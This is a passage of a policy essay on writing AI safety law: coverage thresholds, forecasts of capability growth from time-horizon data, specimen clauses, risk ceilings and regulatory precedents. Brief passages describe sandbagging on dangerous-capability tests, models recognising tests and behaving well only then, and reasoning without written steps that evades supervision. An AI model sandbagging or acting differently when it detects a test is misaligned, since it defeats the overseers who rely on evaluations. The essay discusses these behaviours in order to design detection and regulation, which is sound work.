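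Spending would work better as an alternative to revenue than as an extra condition. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026. According to the summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic has an interest here, since it almost certainly exceeds both thresholds and the "or" mainly brings in rivals with little revenue, but this is still the better rule. A developer could try to avoid it by splitting the work among several ventures with separate owners, or by accepting free computing time from an investor, so the definition of spending should include the market value of anything the developer receives free.

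The law can also let a regulator designate models or companies case by case. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if it judges the model to be as capable as those above. President Trump's executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models set no compute figure and left the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency, Mondaq reports. Designation can cover cases that the law's drafters did not foresee. But the regulator has to know that the model exists, and a developer can lobby against the decision or challenge it in court while continuing to use the model.

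Entity-based coverage applies the duties to a company and everything it does with AI, including models it never releases. This suits the risks of internal use, and it closes the distillation gap for any developer already under the law. The state laws are partly entity-based, because they use company size to assign duties, but those duties still concern frontier models. California may go further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the governor's office to put every major AI company under continuing independent oversight, though these are not yet law. A company could respond to entity-based coverage by moving its riskiest research into a separate firm, and a small company with one dangerous model would not be covered.

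The best rule would count a model as a frontier model if it passes either the compute threshold or a listed capability test, and would give a developer the heavier duties if it passes either the revenue or the spending test. Those duties should cover all of that developer's general-purpose models above a much lower compute floor, which would bring in most distilled versions.

The regulator should review the thresholds every year and be able to raise or lower them. Before lowering the compute threshold, it should have to publish test results showing that a model below the threshold has a dangerous capability. A lower threshold would also cover some harmless models, so the regulator should be able to exempt a model quickly when the evidence shows that it poses little risk.

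## How far ahead a duty can be fixed when AI capability is hard to forecast

A regulator that reviews its thresholds every year can correct a bad guess quickly. A number in a statute may stand for much longer, so its drafter has to consider what AI will be able to do when the duty starts to apply. A duty's lead time is the period between fixing it in law and the date someone must meet it. Carbon budgets have a lead time of about twelve years. A common objection to targets for AI developers is that nobody can forecast AI capability even two years ahead.

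The objection that AI capability is hard to forecast combines three forecasts: how fast AI improves on average, when a model will first have a particular dangerous ability, and how much harm will follow. The average rate of improvement has been fairly steady since 2024. Forecasters have done badly at predicting when particular abilities will appear, and there is almost no record by which to judge their forecasts of harm.

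### Measuring the rate of progress

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced it in a March 2025 paper. Most of the tasks involve software.

1. People with the relevant skills attempt each task, with extra pay for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, as *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains.
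2. Each model attempts the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
3. METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

If horizons double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lead time of L days.

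A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. An employer wants a system that nearly always succeeds, but a criminal who can easily repeat an attack a hundred times may be content with a 5% success rate. A law against misuse should therefore focus mainly on the longer horizons at lower success rates.

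The human times are also uncertain. Some tasks had only a few successful attempts and others had none, so METR had to estimate the time. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. A drafter can therefore rely more on the trend than on any one model's horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

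### How much the doubling time matters

In a March 2025 paper, METR estimated the doubling time at 207 days, using models released since 2019. In a revised version published in January 2026, METR estimated it at 89 days, using models released since 2024.

Part of the difference comes from the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR also added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Later estimates are around four months. The newest, from November 2026, is 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

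The governor of Illinois signed the state's act on 6 July 2026, and its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a lead time of 544 days. The table shows how much time horizons would grow over this and other lead times.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in 544 days | Growth in five years | Doublings in twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8 times | 6 times | 450 times | 21 |
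| 4 months | 2.8 times | 22 times | 33,000 times | 36 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 31 times | 100,000 times | 40 |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 69 times | 1.5 million times | 49 |

These figures are not forecasts. They show how much the result depends on the assumed growth rate. Over the Illinois lead time, a horizon of one working week would grow to about six weeks at the slowest rate and to well over a year at the fastest. After five years at the fastest rate, it would reach about 30,000 years, which has no practical meaning.

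Even the starting point for a forecast was uncertain when Illinois passed its law. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that most of the original tasks take people eight hours or less, and METR later called estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A test can set an upper limit on a model's estimated ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

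METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results from the new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about one working week on these tasks. The longer tasks help for now, but if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will reach about ten working weeks a year later, and METR will need people willing to spend months on a single test task.

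### Whether the average rate is steady

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

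A steady rise in the index is consistent with time horizons that double every few months, because the index's scale turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 14 to 16.4 points a year is then a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months.

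So the rate has been steady enough to be useful. A drafter who used Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time in August 2025 would have expected 16-fold growth over an eighteen-month lead time like that of Illinois. The latest reading implies 31-fold growth over the same period. An error of a factor of two is tolerable for many purposes.

A steady trend can break when developers find a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The fourth did not, and the data were not enough to determine a precise growth rate. Progress can also slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The readings from 2026 show no return to seven-month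 doublings, but the prediction also covers 2027.

A second break may already have begun, because AI systems now help build their successors. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure the effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the doubled rate lasts, eighteen months of lead time will bring about as much progress as three years did before.

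One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also says the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

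People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Both findings can be true, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The cause matters for a forecast because spending has to slow when investors can't or won't provide more money, whereas a speed-up that comes from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

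OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's figure for the whole frontier. On present evidence, a drafter should expect some acceleration across the industry but should not write a law that makes sense only if the pace doubles again.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Using figures from inside the companies, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that the task length for OpenAI's models grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular forecasts implied.

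The underlying data support him only in part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of research tasks its agents finish unaided rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October.

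This calculation is rough, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But the calculation suggests that the agents learned to sometimes finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam is right about how far a company can rely on them. But for someone who needs only an occasional success, real-world progress has been nearly as fast as the benchmarks suggest, though from a much lower level.

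Models are weakest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models' weakness at tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback offers less protection against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. An intruder finds out at once whether an attack worked, so hacking resembles the coding tasks on which models improve fastest. Someone making a pathogen has to do slow physical work and interpret ambiguous results. A drafter should expect cyber capability to follow the benchmark trend more closely than biological capability does, and should be wary of using one timetable for both.

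### When a particular ability arrives

Knowing the average rate is not enough to predict when a model will first be able to do a specific dangerous thing. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Both are ordinary work at the company, and a single average does not show the difference.

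A level of AI capability that researchers expected around 2030 probably arrived within months of their forecast. They were forecasting how well models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, an ability that makes models more difficult to supervise because developers read the written reasoning for signs of trouble. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that models could have a time horizon of over 7 minutes on such problems by 2028, and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

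The estimate was imprecise because Astra had nearly saturated the tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost all of it, so their scores no longer show which model is better. If a statute names a test, that test may become saturated before the duty begins, even if the ability it was meant to measure is still growing.

OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training are another example of how loosely a general score can be tied to particular abilities. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply. In that time OpenAI's models gained most of their new abilities through later training, which this measure does not capture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had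 predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Even well-informed forecasters err in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about three hours. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

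METR's own wording has also dated. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said that AI agents might match human researchers at months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. Fifteen months later, extending the newest trend from a horizon of one working week gives a three-month horizon by about the end of 2027. The 2025 forecast may still prove correct, but it would have been little help in deciding whether a duty should start in 2028 or 2033. AI agents could also reach three months on the benchmark well before they can carry out a real research project of that length.

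METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts within weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle in which AI improves AI) "in 2027 after all". Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and notes that small changes in acceleration change the date dramatically.

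A bill takes months to pass even when nobody opposes it. If its start date is based on a forecast of when AI will gain some capability, that forecast may have changed by the time the legislature votes.

### How much harm follows

Harm is the hardest of the three to predict because it depends on people as well as models. Someone has to want to cause it, get access to a capable model and overcome the defences, which may also use AI. A model that finds software flaws faster helps both the companies that patch them and the attackers who exploit them, and nobody knows which will gain more in a given year.

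No mass deaths caused by AI are on record, so their frequency can't be calculated from past cases. The July breach of Hugging Face gives little idea of how often an AI incident would kill people. Expert opinion varies as a result. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones describes the idea of an overthrow by May as an outlier, even among the people who worry most about AI.

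A statutory limit on deaths from AI by a certain year would be impossible to plan for, and a year without deaths would not prove that the safeguards had worked. But a legislature can require safeguards without forecasting harm. Fire codes do this without predicting which buildings will burn, though they draw on long experience of which precautions work, and AI regulators have only started to gather such experience.

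### What a drafter can assume at each lead time

A drafter can assume that in six months the best models will have time horizons about two to four times as long as today's. Developers can predict much of this increase because they already have the models. METR's researchers learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. A duty this far ahead can reasonably set a fixed number, such as the share of attempted misuse that a safeguard must stop on a named test, provided the test is not already close to saturation.

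Over eighteen months, growth of 20 to 30 times is a sensible central assumption, but the law should still work if the figure is 6 or 70. It can fix, as Illinois mostly does, who must hire an auditor, what records a developer must keep and which staff the auditor may interview, because none of these depends on how capable the models are.

A lead time of this length also gives auditors the time they need to develop a standard for rigorous audits of frontier developers and to train people. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no such standard exists yet. The numbers don't have to be fixed this far ahead. A regulator can set them a few months before the duty starts, or the statute can tie them to a measured ability through a conditional target.

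Nobody can predict what the best models will be able to do in five years reliably enough to write the prediction into law. We can much more safely assume that abilities only a few frontier models have today will be cheap and widespread by then, because the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly. A statute can still create a regulator, give it powers over developers and require regular reviews. It can also set a limit on acceptable risk to the public, because that limit is a political judgement and does not depend on how fast the models improve.

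## Choosing targets that survive a wrong forecast

A regulator that sets numerical targets only a few months ahead still has to decide what they should measure. Existing rules offer little help. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for proof that high-risk systems are safe, but none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Developers have not supplied these limits either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on how well it states its risk tolerance in numbers.

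### Five specimen clauses

A drafter can choose among five kinds of target. The clauses below come from an imaginary law passed in January 2027, and all their numbers are invented.

1. **Dated capability limit.** "From 1 July 2028, a developer may not deploy a model whose 50% time horizon exceeds 1,000 hours on the regulator's cyberattack tests."
2. **Dated safety performance level.** "From 1 July 2028, no more than 1% of expert attempts to obtain prohibited weapons help from a deployed model may succeed."
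3. **Conditional target.** "Once a model can break into the regulator's test network unaided in 10% of attempts, the developer may not use or deploy it until an assessor confirms that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse it that way."
4. **Numerical risk ceiling.** "The chance that a developer's models cause an incident killing more than 50 people may not exceed 1 in 100,000 in any year."
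5. **Dated institutional target.** "By 1 July 2028, a large frontier developer must have a security team on duty at all hours, keep its models on systems that a professional criminal group could not break into, and be able to give an auditor any model's full test records within two days."

Suppose the best models start with a time horizon of 40 hours on the cyberattack tests, and the drafter expects it to double every four months. After eighteen months, in July 2028, it would reach about 900 hours, so the 1,000-hour limit would stop only a model that was ahead of the field. If progress were half as fast as expected, the horizon would reach about 190 hours by then. If progress were three times as fast, the horizon would pass 400,000 hours, or over 200 years of one person's work.

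| Target | At half the expected rate | At three times the expected rate | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated capability limit | Trivial | Impossible to enforce | Test the model half-heartedly |
| Dated safety performance level | Useful, perhaps easy | Harder to meet, and protects less | Make the model refuse harmless requests too |
| Conditional target | Dormant | Applies early and may delay a model | Test the model half-heartedly |
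| Numerical risk ceiling | Number still valid, estimate weak | Number still valid, estimate soon out of date | Shade every assumption |
| Dated institutional target | Useful, a little early | Achievable but perhaps too weak | Comply on paper |

The dated capability limit is the worst of the five. In the fast scenario, models pass 1,000 hours around July 2027, a year before the limit starts. By July 2028 many businesses would depend on them, and the legislature would have to ban products in daily use or repeal the law. It would probably repeal the law. A capability limit makes more sense for an ability that no developer should ever release, but that limit needs no future date.

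The safety performance level lasts longer, but a fixed percentage protects less as attackers automate their work. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^n. For 300 attempts, that probability is 95%. To keep the same attacker's overall chance at 5%, the safeguard could let through only about 0.017% of attempts.

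A stricter number also takes much more testing. When n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. So 300 failed attempts support a claim that the rate is below 1%, but a claim that it is below 0.017% needs about 17,500. The clause should therefore specify how many attempts the testers make, and with what time and tools. It also needs a limit on refusals of legitimate requests, because a model that refuses every question about biology would otherwise pass.

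Conditional targets are often called if-then commitments, and several developers already use them in their own frameworks. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a binding version with the same four risk levels for every developer. A developer could not deploy a model at level 3 until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. If a model might reach level 4 before its next test, the developer would have to stop developing it until stronger safeguards were in place.

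The advantage of such a clause is that nobody has to guess when models will gain the ability. Suppose the drafter expects that to take eighteen months, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. If progress is half as fast as expected, models gain the ability after three years, and until then the clause places almost no burden on developers. If progress is three times as fast, they gain it after six months. A developer that began work on the safeguard when the law passed would then have to leave its model idle for three months, which is a tolerable delay when the forecast was wrong by a factor of three.

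A conditional target works badly when nobody knows how to build the safeguard it requires. The target then becomes a ban of unknown length, which gives the developer a strong reason not to find the ability that triggers it.

The institutional target hardly depends on the forecast, since a company can keep good records however fast its models improve. But the level of security it requires may turn out to be too low. Defences that keep out criminals may not keep out a foreign intelligence service, which has more reason to steal models as they become more powerful. A company can also meet the target by hiring a security team, then ignore the team's advice. The institutional target is most useful as preparation for a conditional one, because it puts the staff and records in place before the condition is met.

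### Risk ceilings

Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

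The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. If other accidents killed 5 in 10,000 people each year, the limit for reactor accidents would be 5 in 10 million.

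These goals took years to write. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC published its action plan in May 1980, a discussion paper on safety goals in February 1982, and the final goals in August 1986. The final goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, although they influenced later rules.

A limit on deaths does not go out of date as models improve, but it is hard to show that a developer is below it. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of an accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities, a method that US regulators first used on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that this works when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. The calculation would also have to start from a list of scenarios, and *Open Problems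 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically set out the ways people could misuse their systems.

A risk estimate might be too uncertain, and too easy to adjust, to be of much use. Suppose a developer expects ten serious attempts a year to use its model for a biological attack, a 1% chance that each attempt gets past the safeguards, and a 0.1% chance that one that gets past them leads to mass deaths. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000, ten times the ceiling in the specimen clause. If each of the three figures could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. The developer could also get under the ceiling by cutting each figure by slightly more than half, and no auditor could prove the lower figures wrong.

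The ceiling also applies to each developer separately, so five developers exactly at the limit would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000.

For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. This is probably the best use of a ceiling for now. The ceiling is too uncertain to enforce by itself, but it gives the regulator a reason for where to set the trigger of a conditional target.

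### Who sets the test and how developers can beat it

A developer that writes its own test can choose one that it will pass. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a severe downturn. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve gave every bank the same three scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate their losses.

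Ayobami suggests a similar division of work for AI. The regulator would define each risk level by listing things a model can do, and the developers, who know their models best, would still run most of the tests. Without common definitions, one company could pause a release while another released a similar model as safe.

A common test creates a new problem because developers will try to get the score they want. On a test for a dangerous ability, that is a low score, which is easy to produce. The developer can make little effort in the test or train the model to refuse that kind of task. A tester can check for this by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's score rises sharply after very little training, the model probably already had the ability.

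If the attacks used in a safeguard test are published, the developer will be tempted to block those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. The regulator should therefore publish its testing method and old tasks but keep the current tasks secret.

Even an honest measurement can miss progress if the law defines the measurement badly. A capability limit set at an 80% success rate would have missed almost all the progress that OpenAI's agents made on the company's research tasks in 2026, because most of that progress appeared only at lower success rates.

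Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In 1997 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had introduced new test procedures to imitate real driving. In 2015 it found that Volkswagen had fitted many of its diesel models with defeat devices, software that reduced emissions during tests but not on the road. A year later Volkswagen agreed to pay more than $1 billion over the excess emissions from its 2.0-litre cars, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026).

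An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the safety performance clause and then fail in use. Regulators can make tests more like ordinary work, compare the results with records of the model's behaviour in use, and examine its internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is reliable yet, so a good result on a behavioural test should count for less when the model shows signs of having detected the test.

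Tests also stop being useful when the best models become too capable for them, as happened with METR's original tasks. In the fast scenario above, the 1,000-hour test would stop being useful long before July 2028, because nobody would have written tasks that take a person 400,000 hours.

A statute can deal with this by setting out when each test expires and how it is replaced. For example, once any model solves 80% of the tasks, the regulator could have 90 days to introduce a harder set. The rule should also cover how to treat new models until the harder set is in place.

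### California's electric car mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, required large carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their cars for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The technology developed more slowly than CARB had expected, as Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) notes.

In 1996, when California had about 1,200 registered electric cars, CARB suspended the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, it assured Californians that the state would have more than 800,000 electric vehicles by 2010. The major carmakers supplied just over 4,000 battery vehicles between 1998 and 2003, according to CARB's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004).

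In 1998 CARB began to give partial credit for very clean cars that still burned fuel, and in 2001 it let large carmakers use such cars for eight of the ten percentage points. A federal judge blocked the 2001 version in June 2002 after a lawsuit over its treatment of hybrids. CARB restarted the percentages from 2005 and offered carmakers another way to comply, which required the industry to produce 250 hydrogen fuel cell cars by 2008 and 25,000 between 2012 and 2014. That forecast was also poor, as California had only ten working hydrogen stations in 2014.

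Zero-emission vehicles made up 25% of new sales in 2023, twenty years after the original deadline for 10%. In 2022 CARB adopted a rule requiring 100% by 2035, but the standards became optional in 2025 after the federal government moved to revoke California's permission to enforce them. CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation* calls the federal action illegal.

The mandate probably did some good. Legal Planet says it may have prompted General Motors to build its electric EV1. CARB, which is not neutral, credits it with advances in hybrids and cleaner petrol cars. But each relaxation gave carmakers a reason to wait for the next one.

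A regulator that relaxes a target should get something specific in return and be able to restore the target quickly. Drafters should copy this part of the 1996 deal. In return for relief from the 2% requirement, seven carmakers signed enforceable contracts to put up to 3,750 advanced battery vehicles on the road, and CARB could bring the requirement back if they broke the contracts.

California responded to missed clean-car targets by moving the deadline, which would be dangerous for AI. A later deadline for clean cars means more years of smog from cars that people already drive, but for an AI safeguard it means releasing a new model without the safeguard. The developer should have to hold the model back until the safeguard works. California was also dealing with technology that progressed too slowly, whereas an AI regulator is more likely to need a way to tighten a target quickly.

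### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set a schedule for cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and gave governments a quick way to change the schedule. The original treaty required them to cut consumption to 50% of the 1986 level. Adjustments in the early 1990s lowered the limit for developed countries to 25% from 1994 and zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had more time to comply.

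The procedure for these changes has four steps.

1. At least every four years, the member countries review the controls, after panels of experts have assessed the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it.
3. The countries try to agree by consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
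4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notification.

Member countries agreed one set of adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992, and these took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. They have used the adjustment procedure seven times, most recently in 2018. It covers only substances already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI law could similarly let the regulator quickly tighten the numerical target for a listed danger but require the legislature's approval to add a new kind of danger.

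The Protocol had advantages that AI regulators lack. Governments could count tonnes of CFCs, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Its process for making changes is also too slow for AI. A change requires six months' notice and takes effect six months after the decision, which adds up to a year. Over that year, time horizons would grow eightfold at the expected rate and about 500-fold at three times that rate. An AI regulator would need to make the same kind of change in weeks and review it more fully afterwards.

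### Setting a number without knowing what is safe enough

Critics of targets who accept all of this can still object that nobody knows how safe a frontier model needs to be, so a legally binding number would be a guess. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk, or even on what good practice would involve. Nuclear regulators had calculated accident probabilities for more than a decade before they published their safety goals, and they still declined to make the goals binding.

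A target based on a bad guess could keep a useful medical model off the market, or move safety staff from a serious danger to the one that the law measures. If a developer met the target, the public might also believe that its model was safe when nobody knew whether it was.

The first number will indeed be arbitrary, but so is the 0.1% in the US nuclear goals. Many in the industry wanted 1%, and no experiment could have settled the matter, because the choice depends on how much risk people will accept in return for electricity. A number chosen in advance is still useful because it prevents a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the results and spent a billion dollars on the model. A regulator can also use three methods that work without an exact answer.

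A ratchet makes a safety target easy to raise and hard to lower. To use one, the regulator needs to know only which direction is better. It might start with the share of attacks that the best current safeguards stop, require every large developer to reach that share within six months, and raise it as safeguards improve.

Ratchets can backfire, because a company whose good result this year becomes its minimum next year has a reason to hold back. Basing the target on the best result in the industry weakens that incentive, because a company that does well also raises the target for its rivals. The regulator must also be able to drop a measure that proves useless, after publishing its evidence.

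A safety margin sets the trigger for a safeguard below the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, to allow for progress between tests. If tests are T months apart and the measured ability doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^(T/d).

| Time between tests | Margin at the expected rate | Margin at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|
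| Six months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

Frequent testing is therefore a good substitute for an accurate forecast. If a developer were tested every month, its trigger could be set much closer to the dangerous level, and it would have less reason to complain that the law restricted harmless models. The calculation leaves out errors in the test itself, which need a further margin.

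Default rules decide what happens when evidence is missing. If a developer has not run a required test, or the test has expired, the law can treat the model as having the dangerous ability until someone shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the evidence. The original *Montreal Protocol* used a similar default, under which its 50% cut would apply unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

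A strict default can also penalize a developer for the regulator's delay. If the developer has asked for a test and the regulator has none ready, the law should allow limited use with close monitoring while they arrange one.

### Whether the numbers belong in the statute

Supporters of standards still disagree about where the numbers should be specified. King wants a statute that sets one outcome, acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves the technical judgement to licensed assessors. He argues that any criteria written for today's models will become inaccurate or irrelevant, and that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate as customers adapt models and build them into larger systems. A general standard would still apply after such changes and, because it contains no forecast, in both of the scenarios above.

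The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) takes a position between King's and a statute that sets many targets. It recommends that Parliament leave most thresholds and evaluation metrics to authorities with enough expertise and money, and it warns that not all of companies' voluntary commitments are easy to turn into legal duties.

The case against a single outcome standard is that assessors would still need a success rate in mind to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, and their rates may differ. If they do not publish those rates, developers can look for a more lenient assessor, and the public cannot tell how much protection it is getting. Courts would also find it hard to say when a company had broken the law.

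Other industries suggest that a law can use both approaches. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the probability of other harms. The paper accepts that AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees because they understand too little about how their models work.

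The statute should contain the outcome standard, the conditional form of the main duties, a deadline for the regulator to publish the numbers, and fallback numbers that apply if the regulator misses that deadline. King's supporters could reply that regulators often miss deadlines, so the fallback numbers would become the real law and go out of date just as he predicts. That risk is serious, so the fallback numbers should expire after a year. From then on, the default rule would treat every untested model as dangerous, which would give developers a strong reason to press the regulator to finish its work.

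## The published safety plan

Until a regulator publishes numerical limits for the whole industry, the only specific limits on a frontier model are those in its developer's own safety framework. Developers had published such plans for two years before any US state required them, and the statutes copy much of what the developers did.

### From company policy to statute

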